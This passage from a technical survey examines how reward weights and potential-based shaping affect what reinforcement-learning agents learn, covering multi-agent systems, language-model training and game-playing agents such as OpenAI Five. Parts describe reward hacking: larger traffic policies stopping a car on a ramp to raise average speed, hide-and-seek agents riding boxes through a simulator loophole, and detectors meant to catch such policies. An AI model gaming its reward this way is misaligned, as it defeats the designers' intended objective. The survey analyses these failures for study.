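In a one-step problem like this, the subtracted term $G(z_{-i})$ doesn't depend on what agent $i$ does, so the difference reward has the same equilibria as the team reward. Over many steps, this can fail. Suppose a warehouse robot backs out of an aisle so that two others can get through and deliver their shelves later. Those deliveries appear both in $G$ and in $G$ without the robot, so they cancel, and the robot gets no credit for making way.

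Devlin and colleagues combined difference rewards with potentials in two ways. *Counterfactual as Potential* (CaP) keeps the team reward and uses $G(s_{-i})$, the team's result without agent $i$, as agent $i$'s potential. This potential changes as the other agents move, but an earlier proof shows that the guarantee still holds if an agent uses the same potential when leaving a state as it did when entering it. *Difference Rewards incorporating Potential-Based Reward Shaping* (DRiP) starts with the difference reward and adds a hand-written potential.

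| What each agent learns from | Equilibria that are sure to survive |
|---|---|
| Team reward plus a hand-written potential | Those of the team reward |
| Difference reward | None in general |
| CaP | Those of the team reward |
| DRiP | Those of the difference reward |

DRiP had the weaker guarantee but performed better. On the one-step beach, it converged 23.8 times as fast as difference rewards alone. But its potential used each agent's number to direct it to a particular section, which nearly specified the solution. A less specific potential also helped in a grid world where four agents had to observe four points of interest near the corners. It only encouraged the agents to move away from the centre, and on a 100 × 100 grid DRiP performed 196 per cent better than difference rewards alone.

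CaP did better than the plain team reward in both settings. It did worse than the team reward with the hand-written potential on the one-step beach, but better when each episode had five steps.

On the large grid, agents that learned only from their own observations did significantly better than agents with plain difference rewards, presumably because agents there rarely got in one another's way. A potential that drew agents to slightly overcrowded sections of the beach lowered the final result with both the team reward and the difference reward.

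### Potentials with weights from a language model

In recent work, language models choose the weights inside a potential. (Others write whole reward functions.) Keddouri, Houhou and colleagues (2026), in *Regime-Conditional Stabilisation of LLM-Augmented Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, define five features of the state by hand, such as how close agents are to their targets and whether they crowd one another. A small model, Qwen 2.5 3B, reads an instruction such as "avoid collisions and focus on global coverage" and returns a weight between 0 and 5 for each feature. The potential is the weighted sum

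$$\Phi(s) = w_1\phi_1(s) + \dots + w_5\phi_5(s)$$

The researchers trained teams of three agents with QMIX, an algorithm that combines the agents' separate value estimates into one for the team. QMIX learns from a memory of up to 5,000 past episodes. There were four conditions: no shaping, new weights after every episode, weights fixed within each phase of training, and smoothed weights. Smoothing used 20 per cent of the model's latest suggestion and 80 per cent of the previous weights. Success rates in per cent, averaged over five seeds, were:

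| Task | No shaping | New weights every episode | Fixed within phases | Smoothed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple Spread (cover three landmarks) | 74.4 | 15.2 | 84.1 | 86.7 |
| Level-Based Foraging (collect food together) | 0.1 | 95.0 | 94.4 | 95.9 |
| StarCraft battle, three against three | 98.8 | 96.4 | 99.8 | 99.9 |

Shaping made the biggest difference in foraging, where agents earn a reward only when enough of them load the same food at the same moment, which they almost never discover by chance. Keddouri and colleagues acknowledge that fixed weights chosen by hand might have worked just as well, but they did not test this, so the result is evidence that the potential helped but doesn't show whether the language model did.

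On Simple Spread, a team that did fairly well without shaping collapsed when the shaping weights kept changing, even though the shaping rewards were only about 5 per cent as large as the original ones. Keddouri and colleagues attribute the collapse to a changing potential, whose terms no longer cancel. But the weights changed only between episodes in this experiment, so the shaping rewards within each episode still cancelled. The memory of past steps, which also figures in their explanation, is a likelier cause. It mixes steps whose shaping rewards came from thousands of different sets of weights, and the learner treats them as if they came from one reward function.

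That explanation does not account for all the results. In a trial with a single seed, a smoothing factor of 0.1, which keeps the weights steadier than 0.2, ended at 42 per cent success, while 0.5, which lets them vary much more, ended at 85 per cent. With VDN, a simpler algorithm that adds the agents' value estimates together, constantly changing weights still gave 75.2 per cent, compared with 80.0 per cent without shaping. The collapse therefore depends heavily on the learning algorithm, and steadier weights are not reliably better.

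Keddouri and colleagues also took a trained Simple Spread team, fixed the weights for a new instruction and trained it for another 5,000 episodes. Success fell from 80 per cent to 0, 0.5 and 0 per cent under three different instructions. A fixed potential leaves the best joint policies unchanged, so the old behaviour was still as good as before, but the learners lost it. The equivalence with starting values suggests that this happened because value estimates that fit the old potential are wrong under the new one by a different amount in each state, much as if training had restarted from bad initial guesses.

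### What the guarantee leaves unprotected

Potential-based shaping preserves the original reward's equilibria, good or bad. In the Braess network, giving each driver a potential could change how quickly the drivers learn their routes, but the only equilibrium would still be four 80-minute trips. With a penalty of 9 per near-collision, a warehouse robot's optimal policy is to park, and no potential will make it deliver shelves. Improving either outcome requires changing the original reward or the environment.

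For the same reason, a potential is unsuitable for expressing the designer's goals. If the potential is lower whenever robots crowd together, they lose points as they approach each other and regain them as they separate, so crowding carries no lasting penalty. An operator who tells Keddouri and colleagues' system to avoid collisions may change what the team learns first, or which of several equilibria it reaches, but not how collisions trade off against coverage in the best joint policy. To change that trade-off, the operator has to change the weights in the original reward.

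Ordinary weighted bonuses do change such trade-offs, often unintentionally. In Abdalwhab and colleagues' factory, a robot earns 15 points for collecting a part and 30 for delivering it, and loses 25 for each new collision. If we ignore discounting and the other reward terms, a delivered part is worth 45 points, so the robot gains from deliveries as long as it averages fewer than 1.8 collisions per part. Without the collection bonus, the limit would be 1.2. If the designer instead gave a potential of 15 to every state in which the robot carries a part, the robot would gain 15 points on collecting the part and lose them again on delivery. It would still get an early reward, and the limit would stay at 1.2.

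## Why the trained policy can differ from the optimal one

Potential-based shaping does not change the optimal policy, but it can change what agents learn, because training only approximates that policy. When a Q-learner updates its estimates after a step, the weights affect only the reward term of the update. The learned behaviour also depends on other choices the designer makes, including the learning rate $\alpha$, the discount factor, how the agent explores, how it stores its estimates and when training stops.

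An agent corrects its estimate of an action's value only when it tries that action. If a warehouse robot needs one particular sequence of ten actions to make its first delivery and picks among four actions at random, it will succeed about once in a million attempts. Until it makes that delivery, a higher weight on deliveries has no effect on what it learns.

Each correction moves an estimate only a fraction $\alpha$ of the way to the value calculated from the latest step. After 20 visits, an estimate has moved 64 per cent of the way to a fixed target if $\alpha$ is 0.05, and 99.7 per cent if $\alpha$ is 0.25. In the simplest version of the algorithm, the effect of a reward at the end of a route also moves back only one step per pass, so the estimate for the first of nine moves does not reflect that reward until the ninth pass. If training stops early, the policy will mostly reflect rewards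 that take few moves to reach.

In a large problem, the agent cannot keep a separate estimate for every state, so a neural network computes the estimates from a limited number of parameters. Correcting the estimate for one state also changes the estimates for others, sometimes in the wrong direction. A small network may also be unable to represent the optimal policy.

The discount factor helps define the optimal policy, but designers often choose it to make learning manageable. A reward nine steps ahead keeps 91 per cent of its value at a discount factor of 0.99, 13 per cent at 0.8 and 0.2 per cent at 0.5. An agent trained at 0.5 may follow the optimal policy for that discount factor and still ignore most of what the designer wanted.

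The size of the rewards can matter too, even though multiplying every weight by 100 leaves the optimal policies unchanged. It also makes no difference to a Q-learner that keeps its estimates in a table, starts them at zero and explores at a fixed rate, because all the estimates simply become 100 times larger. With a neural network, larger rewards can cause larger and less stable changes to the parameters. One expert in the study by Booth and colleagues tried rewards between −0.1 and 1 for the food-and-water grid, but submitted rewards between −5 and 100. Booth and colleagues tested both with DDQN, a form of Q-learning that uses neural networks. Averaged over training, the agent was fed for about 28 of 200 steps with the first version and for 0.2 with the second. (The proportions between the rewards differ as well, so size may not be the only cause.)

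### The same rewards under different settings

Booth and colleagues also ran computational experiments to test whether a reward function that works well under one setting works well under another. They gave each of the four rewards in the food-and-water grid one of nine values between −1 and 1, and left out combinations that obviously favour staying at the water. For each of the resulting 5,196 reward functions, they trained ten Q-learning agents per setting for 2,000 episodes and counted the steps on which the agents were fed. The count covers all of training, so a reward function scores higher if agents learn from it quickly.

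They then ranked the reward functions under each setting and compared the rankings. A second experiment compared four algorithms on 107 expert-written reward functions that were valid in easy layouts.

| Settings compared | Reward functions | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Discount factors 0.99 and 0.8 | 5,196 | 0.07 |
| Discount factors 0.99 and 0.5 | 5,196 | 0.04 |
| Discount factors 0.8 and 0.5 | 5,196 | 0.12 |
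| Learning rates 0.25 and 0.05 | 5,196 | 0.11 |
| PPO and A2C | 107 | 0.25 |
| PPO and Q-learning | 107 | 0.13 |
| A2C and DDQN | 107 | −0.01 |
| PPO and DDQN | 107 | −0.04 |
| DDQN and Q-learning | 107 | −0.06 |
| A2C and Q-learning | 107 | −0.08 |

The correlation is Kendall's tau-b, as in the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient. Ignoring ties, a correlation of $\tau$ means that two randomly chosen reward functions rank in the same order under both settings with probability $(1+\tau)/2$. That probability is 52 per cent for a correlation of 0.04 and 56 per cent for 0.12, compared with 50 per cent by chance. A designer who knows that one set of weights beats another at a discount factor of 0.99 therefore knows almost nothing about which is better at 0.5. The highest correlation, between the related algorithms PPO and A2C, is 0.25, which still gives a probability of only 62 per cent.

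Some individual differences were very large. One reward function gives 0.1 when the agent is fed and not thirsty, and −1 otherwise. Agents trained on it were fed for an estimated 43 to 51 steps per episode at a discount factor of 0.8, but only 2 to 10 steps at 0.99. Another reward function seemed to work far better with DDQN (46 steps) than with A2C (0.02 steps). When Booth and colleagues repeated that comparison with 30 more runs, the gap narrowed to about 28 steps against 3, as one would expect when repeating the most extreme of many comparisons.

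Chance may also have lowered the correlations. Ten agents per reward function give only a rough estimate, and if many of the reward functions hardly work, their ranking is mostly chance. A different discount factor can change the optimal policy, so some of the disagreement would remain even with perfect learning. The learning rate cannot change the optimal policy, yet the correlation across learning rates is only 0.11. These results come from one small grid, so the exact figures may not carry over to other tasks.

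A designer who changes the algorithm, the discount factor or the learning rate should test the reward weights again. Comparisons between algorithms need the same care, since a shared reward function may favour the algorithm it was tuned for. If performance drops when researchers remove a component of an algorithm, the component may be useful, or the reward may have suited the original version better.

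Tuning the reward did not always help. The plain objective was the best of the 107 reward functions for both PPO and A2C. At a discount factor of 0.99, the best of the 5,196 reward functions gave 0.5 when the agent was fed and −0.05 when it was hungry, whether or not it was thirsty. Since every episode has 200 steps, this reward is equivalent to the plain objective.

### Stronger learners and flawed rewards

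An agent that learns better gets closer to the optimal policy, which helps only if that policy is good. Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, made an early systematic study of what happens when it isn't. They wrote nine flawed rewards for simulations of traffic, pandemic restrictions and insulin dosing, and for the Atari game Riverraid. They trained agents on these rewards and scored the agents on a separate "true reward" that represented the intended objective. They mainly varied the size of the neural networks, which they increased by a factor of 100 to 10,000.

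The flaws were of three kinds. A misweighted reward includes the right terms but gives them the wrong relative importance, such as too small a penalty for changing lanes. In an "ontological" error, the reward measures the wrong quantity, such as average speed instead of travel time. In a scope error, the reward covers only part of what matters, such as traffic near one junction.

| Kind of error | Rewards tested | True reward fell | Abrupt change as networks grew |
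|---|---|---|---|
| Misweighting | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| Ontological | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| Scope | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| All | 9 | 5 | 4 |

One ontological error concerned cars merging onto a highway. The trained policy controlled some of the cars, and the rest imitated human drivers. The objective was a short average commute, but the reward was average speed. Small networks learned to let a car merge, which slowed the other cars slightly, while larger networks learned to stop the car on the ramp.

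When the reward is average speed, a policy can score higher by stopping a car from merging. Suppose nine cars are on the highway and one is waiting to join. If it merges and all ten drive at 25 metres per second, the average speed is 25. If it stops and the other nine drive at 30, the average is 27, but the people in the stopped car never arrive. The small networks did better on the intended objective because they had not found the optimal policy for the reward.

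Factors other than network size also affected the true reward. In the traffic simulation, finer control over acceleration lowered it while leaving the training reward about the same. Some flawed rewards did no harm, however. In one version of Riverraid, the training reward was for surviving while shooting as little as possible, and the true reward was the game score. Larger networks shot less but survived longer, so they scored more points.

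The evidence on misweighting in Riverraid is unclear. Pan and colleagues list no drop in true reward in their summary table for an agent with too small a penalty for jerky movement, but they report in the text that longer training on this kind of reward first raised the true reward and then lowered it. The most likely explanation is that the table covers larger networks and the text covers longer training, but they don't explain the difference. They also describe the objective as points in the table and as survival time in the text. If this case counts as a failure, two of the four misweighted rewards did harm, rather than one.

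Pan and colleagues found a negative correlation between the training reward and the true reward only in the merging case. In other cases the correlation was positive, but training still lowered the true reward. Checking that the two usually rise together would therefore have missed most of the failures.

Because the abrupt changes came with little warning, Pan and colleagues also tested whether a program could detect bad policies without access to the true reward. Each detector compared an unknown policy's actions with those of a trusted policy with acceptable performance in the same situations. A detector's score was how often it rated a problematic policy as more suspicious than an acceptable one, so guessing would score 50 per cent. Three detectors scored between 45 and 89 per cent on five tasks, and each scored below 60 per cent on at least one. In the merging case, the best score was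 71 per cent. These figures are rough because each task included only 10 to 23 policies. Comparing actions also has a basic weakness, since a policy may differ from the trusted one because it is better.

### When training rescales the terms

Recent work on language models has found another way for weights to lose their intended meaning. Developers now often train these models on several rewards at once, for example one for a correct answer and one for the right format. The policy is the language model itself, and an episode is one written answer. In a widely used algorithm, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), the model writes several answers to the same question. Each answer then gets an *advantage*, which determines how much training raises or lowers its probability:

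$$A_j = \frac{r_j - \mathrm{mean}(r)}{\mathrm{std}(r)}$$

The mean and standard deviation are those of the rewards in the group. If $r$ is a weighted sum, each term's influence depends on its weight times its spread within the group. Suppose correctness is 0 or 1 and a style score varies between 0.8 and 0.9. With equal weights, the difference between a right and a wrong answer changes $r$ ten times as much as the largest difference in style.

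If all answers in a group score the same on a reward term, that term has no influence, whatever its weight. A model that solves a hard problem once in 100 attempts will produce no correct answer in 96 per cent of groups of four, and in those groups only terms other than correctness affect what it learns.

*Two is better than one* (2026) reports a case in which a difference in scale between two rewards lowered accuracy. One reward was a voting score between 0 and 1, and the other measured the model's certainty on a different scale. When the researchers added the two before normalising, the certainty reward dominated the training signal by a factor of roughly ten.

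Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *GDPO*, point out that normalising a sum also hides differences between answers. Take two answers and two pass-or-fail tests. If one answer passes both tests and the other passes neither, the better answer gets an advantage of 0.71. It gets the same 0.71 if it passes only one test. Their method normalises each reward separately, multiplies the results by the weights and then adds them, which gives 1.41 in the first case and 0.71 in the second. (A further step keeps the updates from growing with the number of rewards.)

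In five runs training a small model to use software tools, GDPO reached higher rewards for both correctness and format than GRPO. It also improved accuracy on competition mathematics by up to 6.3 per cent for one model and 2.3 per cent for another. *LightningRL* (2026) similarly normalises accuracy and speed separately, so that each counts equally whatever its raw size.

Normalising each reward separately changes the trade-off that the weights express, so the same weights can favour different behaviour. Suppose one answer is correct and scores 0.8 for style, and another is wrong and scores 0.9. With equal weights, the plain sum favours the correct answer by 1.8 to 0.9. After separate normalisation, the correct answer gets 0.71 for correctness and −0.71 for style, so its advantage is zero. With a slightly higher weight on style, training would favour the wrong answer.

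*BalCapRL* (2026) proves that if rewards are added before they are normalised, any two answers in a group with the same weighted sum get the same advantage, and treats this as a loss of information. But answers with the same weighted sum are meant to count as equally good. If the weights are the trade-offs the designer wants, normalising each reward separately is justified only if it improves learning. Experiments by Liu and colleagues provide some evidence that it does.

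Separate normalisation does not solve every problem with weights. Liu and colleagues found that when one objective is much easier than another, a model often concentrates on the easy one regardless of the weights. They gave the easy reward only if the answer reached a set score on the hard objective, which improved the priority objective more than a larger weight did. Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Each Reward to Its Relevant Tokens*, add that GDPO applies each reward evenly to the whole answer, even if the reward depends on only a few words. They propose concentrating the reward on those words.

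### A large effect and a small one

Rombach, Lauer and Mehdiyev (2026), in *Improving LLM-Generated Process Model Quality Through Reinforcement Learning*, trained language models to turn written descriptions of business processes into diagrams. The reward combined three scores between 0 and 1: syntax (whether the diagram follows the rules of the notation), readability, and fidelity to the description. An invalid diagram cost 1 point. The researchers compared equal weights with versions that gave one score 60 per cent of the weight and the other two 20 per cent each. For Llama 3.1 8B, which had first learned from example diagrams, the results on 105 new descriptions were:

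| Training | Syntax | Readability | Fidelity | Valid diagrams |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Examples only | 0.824 | 0.794 | 0.561 | 36 |
| Equal weights | 0.926 | 0.934 | 0.594 | 102 |
| 60% on syntax | 0.662 | 0.884 | 0.551 | 82 |
| 60% on readability | 0.871 | 0.813 | 0.593 | 82 |
| 60% on fidelity | 0.801 | 0.822 | 0.564 | 38 |

Each score given more weight ended up lower than it was with equal weights. With 60 per cent of the weight on syntax, the syntax score fell from 0.926 to 0.662, or from about 15 of the 16 rules to about 11. These scores are averages over valid diagrams only.

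These worse diagrams were not optimal even under the syntax-weighted reward. The model trained on that reward averages 0.32 per description, counting invalid diagrams, while the equally weighted model would average 0.81 under the same reward. Training therefore missed a much better policy that was reachable from the same starting point.

Rombach and colleagues suggest that the ranking within each group came to depend mainly on syntax, where the model's diagrams differed too little to give a clear signal. Chance is another possible explanation. They trained with equal weights using two separately written programs that compute the same reward, and the syntax scores were 0.926 and 0.869. When Llama started without the example diagrams, the scores were 0.664 and 0.839. One equally weighted run ended almost exactly as low as the syntax-weighted one. The study's significance tests compare the diagrams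 of finished models, so they don't show how much a second training run would differ.

The extra weight on syntax had little effect on the other model, Qwen 2.5 14B, whose syntax score went from 0.888 to 0.881. Removing the penalty for invalid diagrams had a much larger effect, and Qwen then produced nearly the same simple diagram structure for every description. Removing the penalty made no significant difference for Llama.

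A clinical study found smaller effects. Hou, Huai and colleagues (2026), in *CAREAgent*, trained a language model to write medical orders, such as prescriptions and tests, from patient records. The reward had terms for format, reasoning and the final answer, each worth 1 or −1 before weighting. The researchers measured F1, a score from 0 to 100 that combines how many of the suggested orders were right with how many of the right orders the model suggested. The results are averages over three runs:

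| Weights (format : reasoning : answer) | MedChain | Private hospital data | ClinicalBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| No reinforcement learning | 29.99 | 23.24 | 28.29 |
| 1 : 1 : 1 | 30.36 | 22.74 | 27.86 |
| 1 : 6 : 3 | 29.57 | 22.93 | 27.69 |
| 1 : 3 : 6 | 31.75 | 23.75 | 31.86 |

The chosen weights, 1:3:6, beat the alternatives by 0.82 to 4.17 points, whereas Llama's syntax score fell by the equivalent of 26 points on a scale of 0 to 100. The measures aren't directly comparable, but the clinical study had no similar collapse, possibly because Hou and colleagues penalised the model for moving far from its starting point. That penalty limits the damage any set of weights can do.

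Even so, reinforcement learning improved the score on all three datasets only when the weights were 1:3:6, with gains of 0.5 to 3.6 points. With either alternative, the model finished within about half a point of its starting score, and usually below it. Rombach and colleagues recommend equal weights as the default, but equal weights would have made Hou and colleagues' reinforcement learning stage almost useless.

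## What reward weights did in multi-agent training

Rombach, Hou and their colleagues could train a model under several sets of weights and compare the results, but designers of large multi-agent systems rarely can, because one training run may take months. Most evidence about weights in these systems comes from designers' accounts of one or two long runs and from some smaller experiments. The accounts of three game-playing systems from 2019 are unusually detailed. More recent work covers simulated traffic and teams of language models.

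### A reward table for Dota 2

*Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2019) describes OpenAI Five, a system that learned the video game Dota 2 by playing against itself for ten months. In the game, two teams of five characters, called heroes, each try to destroy the main building in the other team's base. OpenAI Five beat the reigning world champions 2–0 in April 2019.

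A game lasts about 45 minutes, or some 20,000 decisions per hero, so a reward for winning alone would arrive very late. The designers added 20 other terms for events that players generally consider good or bad, including these:

| Event | Points | Who gets them |
|---|---|---|
| Team wins | 5 | Every hero on the team |
| Team destroys a barracks | 6 | Every hero on the team |
| Team destroys a tower | 2.25 to 4.5 | Every hero on the team |
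| Hero dies | −1 | That hero |
| Hero gains gold | 0.006 per unit | That hero |
| Hero gains experience | 0.002 per point | That hero |
| Hero kills an enemy hero | −0.6 | That hero |
| Hero is in the wrong lane | −0.15 per second | That hero |

An agent loses 0.6 points for killing an enemy hero, even though kills are useful. A kill also brings a lot of gold and experience, which earn points too, and the designers used the negative weight to reduce the total reward for a kill. Anyone who saw only that weight would think the reward discourages kills.

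A barracks has a larger reward weight than a win, but the designers multiplied every reward except the one for winning by $0.6^{T/10}$, where $T$ is the number of minutes played. After 45 minutes, a barracks is worth 0.6 points and a win is still worth 5. Heroes become much more powerful during a game and collect more reward towards the end, so without this factor training would have neglected the early game. The designers also subtracted the enemy team's average reward from each hero's reward, so that anything that helps one team hurts the other.

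They wrote this reward function at the start of the project, based on their own knowledge of the game, and made only minor changes later. To see how much the extra terms helped, they trained a smaller system on wins and losses alone. They rated its skill with TrueSkill, which is computed from match results. On their scale, random play scores 0, a simple hand-written program about 105 and the version that beat the champions 254. The system without extra terms reached 155, though it needed far more experience than one with the full reward. It played the early game less well but learned to coordinate fights towards the end. The extra terms therefore made learning much faster, but agents could become moderately skilled without them. (The designers also made this system weigh distant rewards more heavily, so the comparison involves two changes.)

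The full reward was still an imperfect measure of winning. A team member accidentally found that setting 128 of the network's learned numbers to zero raised its win rate against the original version to about 55 per cent. The shaped reward stayed about the same, and Berner and colleagues believe this is why training had not found the improvement.

### From individual to shared rewards

Many of the terms reward a single hero. A hero that received only its own points would often have little reason to help a teammate. If all five heroes shared every point equally, each would also receive points for what the others did and would find it harder to learn which of its own actions had helped. The designers therefore used a weight called *team spirit*, $\tau$, to mix the two kinds of reward:

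$$r_i = (1-\tau)\rho_i + \tau\bar{\rho}$$

Here $\rho_i$ is the hero's own reward and $\bar{\rho}$ is the team's average. Team spirit leaves the team's total unchanged, because the other heroes receive whatever one hero gives up. A joint policy that maximises the team's total at one value of $\tau$ therefore maximises it at every value. But $\tau$ changes how much each hero gains by helping the others, much like the weight on the other agent's payoff in the Prisoner's Dilemma.

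Suppose a hero can sacrifice itself so that its teammates earn more individual points. Leaving aside what the enemy gains, the formula gives:

| Team spirit | Dying hero loses | Each teammate loses | Teammates must gain, in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0 | No gain is enough |
| 0.3 | 0.76 | 0.06 | 12.7 |
| 0.8 | 0.36 | 0.16 | 2.25 |
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 1 |

The last column shows how many points the teammates must gain for the sacrifice to increase the reward of the hero that dies. At 0.3 they would need a very large gain, while at 1 a teammate's points count as much as the hero's own.

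The designers ultimately wanted a team spirit of 1, since the team wins or loses together. They started at 0.3 so that heroes would receive a clearer signal while learning basic fighting skills, and raised it to 1 during training. In a second run from scratch, called Rerun, they began raising it from 0.3 to 0.8 after 13 days. They planned to raise it to 1 later, but Rerun reached the skill of the version that beat the champions before then.

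Shorter experiments support starting with low team spirit. Agents with no team spirit improved fastest up to a TrueSkill of about 125, but by 150 a value of 0.5 was best. These experiments ended far below expert level. Berner and colleagues expect a value of 1 to be best late in training, but they did not test this, and Rerun succeeded without using that value.

Shared rewards can also discourage an agent from exploring, as Hausknecht observed in earlier work on cooperating agents. If one agent learns a reasonable policy first, its teammate's exploration may disrupt that policy and lower the shared reward. The teammate then learns to stop exploring before it has learned anything useful.

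The order of changes also seems to have mattered. When a hero carrying the item Divine Rapier dies, it drops the item and an enemy can pick it up. In the original run, the designers added Divine Rapier without problems after team spirit had reached 1. In Rerun it was available from the start, and the agents' skill declined as they began to use it. When the designers repeated the experiment without the item, skill kept rising. They suspect that passing such a valuable item between heroes made rewards too variable for the agents to learn to predict, and that higher team spirit had prevented this in the original run.

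Three lanes connect the two bases, and during training the five heroes developed a habit of staying together in one lane and fighting whoever came their way. They earned quick rewards but gave up the resources of the other lanes. To break the habit, the designers assigned each hero to randomly chosen lanes and deducted 0.15 points for every second outside them, so that seven seconds in the wrong lane lost a hero more points than dying. A later experiment with and without these assignments found little difference, and Berner and colleagues concluded that the penalty may have been unnecessary. Without that experiment, anyone looking at the final system could easily have credited the penalty with breaking the habit.

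### Soccer players that stop chasing the ball

In *Emergent Coordination Through Competition*, Liu, Lever and colleagues (2019) trained simulated players for two-against-two soccer. The reward had four terms: scoring a goal, conceding one, the player's speed towards the ball, and the ball's speed towards the opponents' goal. The researchers used population-based training to adjust the weights. They trained 32 agents at once, and an agent that fell too far behind another copied the stronger agent's network and some of its settings, with small random changes. Match results decided which agents were copied, so weights that helped agents win could spread.

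A player could keep earning points from the term for speed towards the ball by running back and forth, which is the same flaw as in the first reward for Randløv and Alstrøm's bicycle. The term for the ball's speed towards the goal is safer because it turns negative when the ball moves away from the goal.

Early in training, the players rushed to the ball and crowded around it. The weight on approaching the ball then fell quickly relative to the other weights. As training went on, teammates spread out more, and passes of over 10 metres became much more common. The weight on conceding goals fell almost to zero at first and rose again towards the end, as the players learned first to score and then to defend.

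To test for cooperation, Liu and colleagues placed a player with the ball in front of two opponents and put a teammate on the left or the right. They ran 100 trials for each side and counted passes and interceptions early in each trial:

| Stage of training | Teammate's side | Passes | Interceptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 billion steps | Left | 0 | 100 |
| 5 billion steps | Right | 31 | 90 |
| 80 billion steps | Left | 76 | 24 |
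| 80 billion steps | Right | 56 | 27 |

None of the four reward terms is about passing. The two shaping terms reward simple movements of a single player or the ball. Passing presumably became common because it helped teams score.

The researchers added parts of the system one at a time to see what each contributed. Agents with the shaping terms learned to beat opponents that moved at random sooner than agents without them. Copying from stronger agents improved results after about 2 billion steps. Adding memory to the part of the network that estimates future reward cut the training needed to match a set of reference teams from 35 billion steps to 22 billion.

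One version had a separate discount factor for each reward term, and these factors also changed during training. The agents came to value goals far in the future, but speed towards the ball only over the short term. This version learned faster but finished slightly behind another version against the reference teams. But it received the highest rating in a tournament among the researchers' own trained teams, so the ranking depended on the opponents.

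No version in these comparisons kept the shaping terms at fixed weights, so the experiment does not establish that players spread out because the weight on approaching the ball fell. Stronger opponents, against whom ball chasing no longer worked, could have caused both the spreading out and the fall in the weight.

### Six strategies from one reward

*Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula* (Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues, 2019) describes a hide-and-seek game in which behaviour changed repeatedly even though the reward weights, unlike those in the soccer experiment, stayed the same. One to three hiders play against one to three seekers in a simulated area with walls, boxes and ramps. Agents can move objects and lock them in place. At each step, every hider gets 1 point if all hiders are out of sight and −1 if a seeker sees any of them, while the seekers get the opposite. Agents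 earn no reward during the first 40 per cent of each episode, which gives the hiders time to prepare.

Another term deducts 10 points from an agent that goes too far outside the play area, which cancels the reward from ten steps of successful hiding. According to a summary by the technology site Packt Hub, hiders without this penalty learned, in rare cases, to take a box and run away with it endlessly. Baker and colleagues also mention hiders that left the area while shielding themselves with boxes. A reward based only on visibility gives these hiders the full reward, since a distant hider behind a box is hard to see.

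The agents went through six strategies:

| Approximate number of episodes | New strategy |
|---|---|
| Start | Seekers chase and hiders run away |
| 25 million | Hiders build shelters from boxes and lock them |
| 100 million | Seekers climb into the shelters with ramps |
| 110 million | Hiders move the ramps to the edge and lock them |
| 380 million | Seekers climb onto a box and ride it to the shelter |
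| Later | Hiders lock all the boxes before building |

Each new strategy was a response to the other team's latest one. Baker and colleagues had expected no new strategies after the locked ramps, and OpenAI, where they worked, reported that it had not known its environment made some of the strategies possible. Seekers could ride a box because the simulator let agents move themselves even when they were not on the ground. Studying the reward would not have revealed this, because the reward has no terms for boxes, ramps or how agents move.

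The strategies also depended on training conditions. When the researchers varied the environment less from game to game, fewer strategies appeared, and some were simpler, such as using boxes as movable shields. The default system updated its network from batches of 64,000 short pieces of experience. Batches of 32,000 also worked, but with 16,000 or fewer, training never reached the stage where hiders lock the ramps.

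The researchers added a penalty to stop agents from leaving the simulated area, but they did not penalise another loophole, box riding, which became one of the best-known results of the experiment. They could make this choice only after seeing the behaviour, and it depended on what they wanted from the research. In a warehouse, robots that rode on the shelves would probably be considered a failure.

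### Driving with many weights at once

A designer who is unsure about a weight can also train agents on a whole range of values. Gigaflow, a driving system that Cusumano-Towner and colleagues published in 2025, gives each simulated car its own randomly drawn reward weights and supplies them to the policy as inputs. The same network then learns to drive cautiously for one set of weights and recklessly for another. This is called *reward conditioning*. (OpenAI Five's designers had briefly tried something similar with four values of team spirit, but dropped it because it didn't seem to help.)

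Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen (2026), in *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, built a similar system on a detailed map of Tartu in Estonia, where they eventually want to use it in a real car. In each training episode, up to 32 cars, buses and bicycles controlled by the same network share an area of 200 by 200 metres. These are the main reward terms, with $C$ for the random weight and $v$ for speed in metres per second:

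| Event | Points | Range of C |
|---|---|---|
| Reaches a waypoint | 0.25 | No random weight |
| Collides with another vehicle | −C(1 + 0.1v) | 0 to 1 |
| Hits the edge of the road | −C(1 + 0.1v) | 0 to 1 |
| Crosses a stop line at a red light | −C | 0 to 1 |
| Accelerates, brakes or turns sharply | −C per step | 0 to 0.01 |

Smaller terms reward vehicles for moving, facing along the road and keeping to a preferred position in the lane, which varies by up to 30 cm either side of the centre.

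A route has at most eight waypoints, worth 2 points in total. At 10 metres per second, the penalty for a collision is also 2 points when $C = 1$, but only 0.1 points when $C = 0.05$, less than half the value of one waypoint. When $C$ is at least 0.5, a collision also ends the trip, so the vehicle loses any points it could still have earned. The effective penalty therefore jumps at $C = 0.5$, and the formula in the table does not include this jump.

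The researchers trained two kinds of network and examined how the weights affected the better-studied one, a Transformer, in the last tenth of its training. Vehicles hit the road edge more often when the weight on doing so was low, but raising the weight above about 0.25 made no further difference. Changing the single warehouse robot's penalty between its thresholds also made no difference. The preferred lane position had a more even effect, and vehicles followed it closely except near the right-hand edge, where there may not have been enough room.

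Collisions depended on both vehicles' weights. Sisask and colleagues report that 8 per cent of collisions were between two vehicles with weights below 0.1, although such pairs made up only 1 per cent of all pairs. In 49 per cent of collisions, at least one vehicle had a weight below 0.1. As the weights were spread evenly between 0 and 1, the other shares follow:

| Vehicles with a weight below 0.1 | Share of pairs | Share of collisions | Collision rate compared with the average |
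|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 1% | 8% | 8 times |
| One | 18% | 41% | 2.3 times |
| Neither | 81% | 51% | 0.6 times |

A vehicle with a higher weight was therefore between three and four times as likely to collide with a reckless partner as with another like itself. If the partner's weight was low, the vehicle's own weight made little difference. Sisask and colleagues suggest that avoiding a collision takes cooperation, which limits what one driver can do alone. Since each vehicle has its own reward, a low weight for one harms the others in ways that its own reward does not include.

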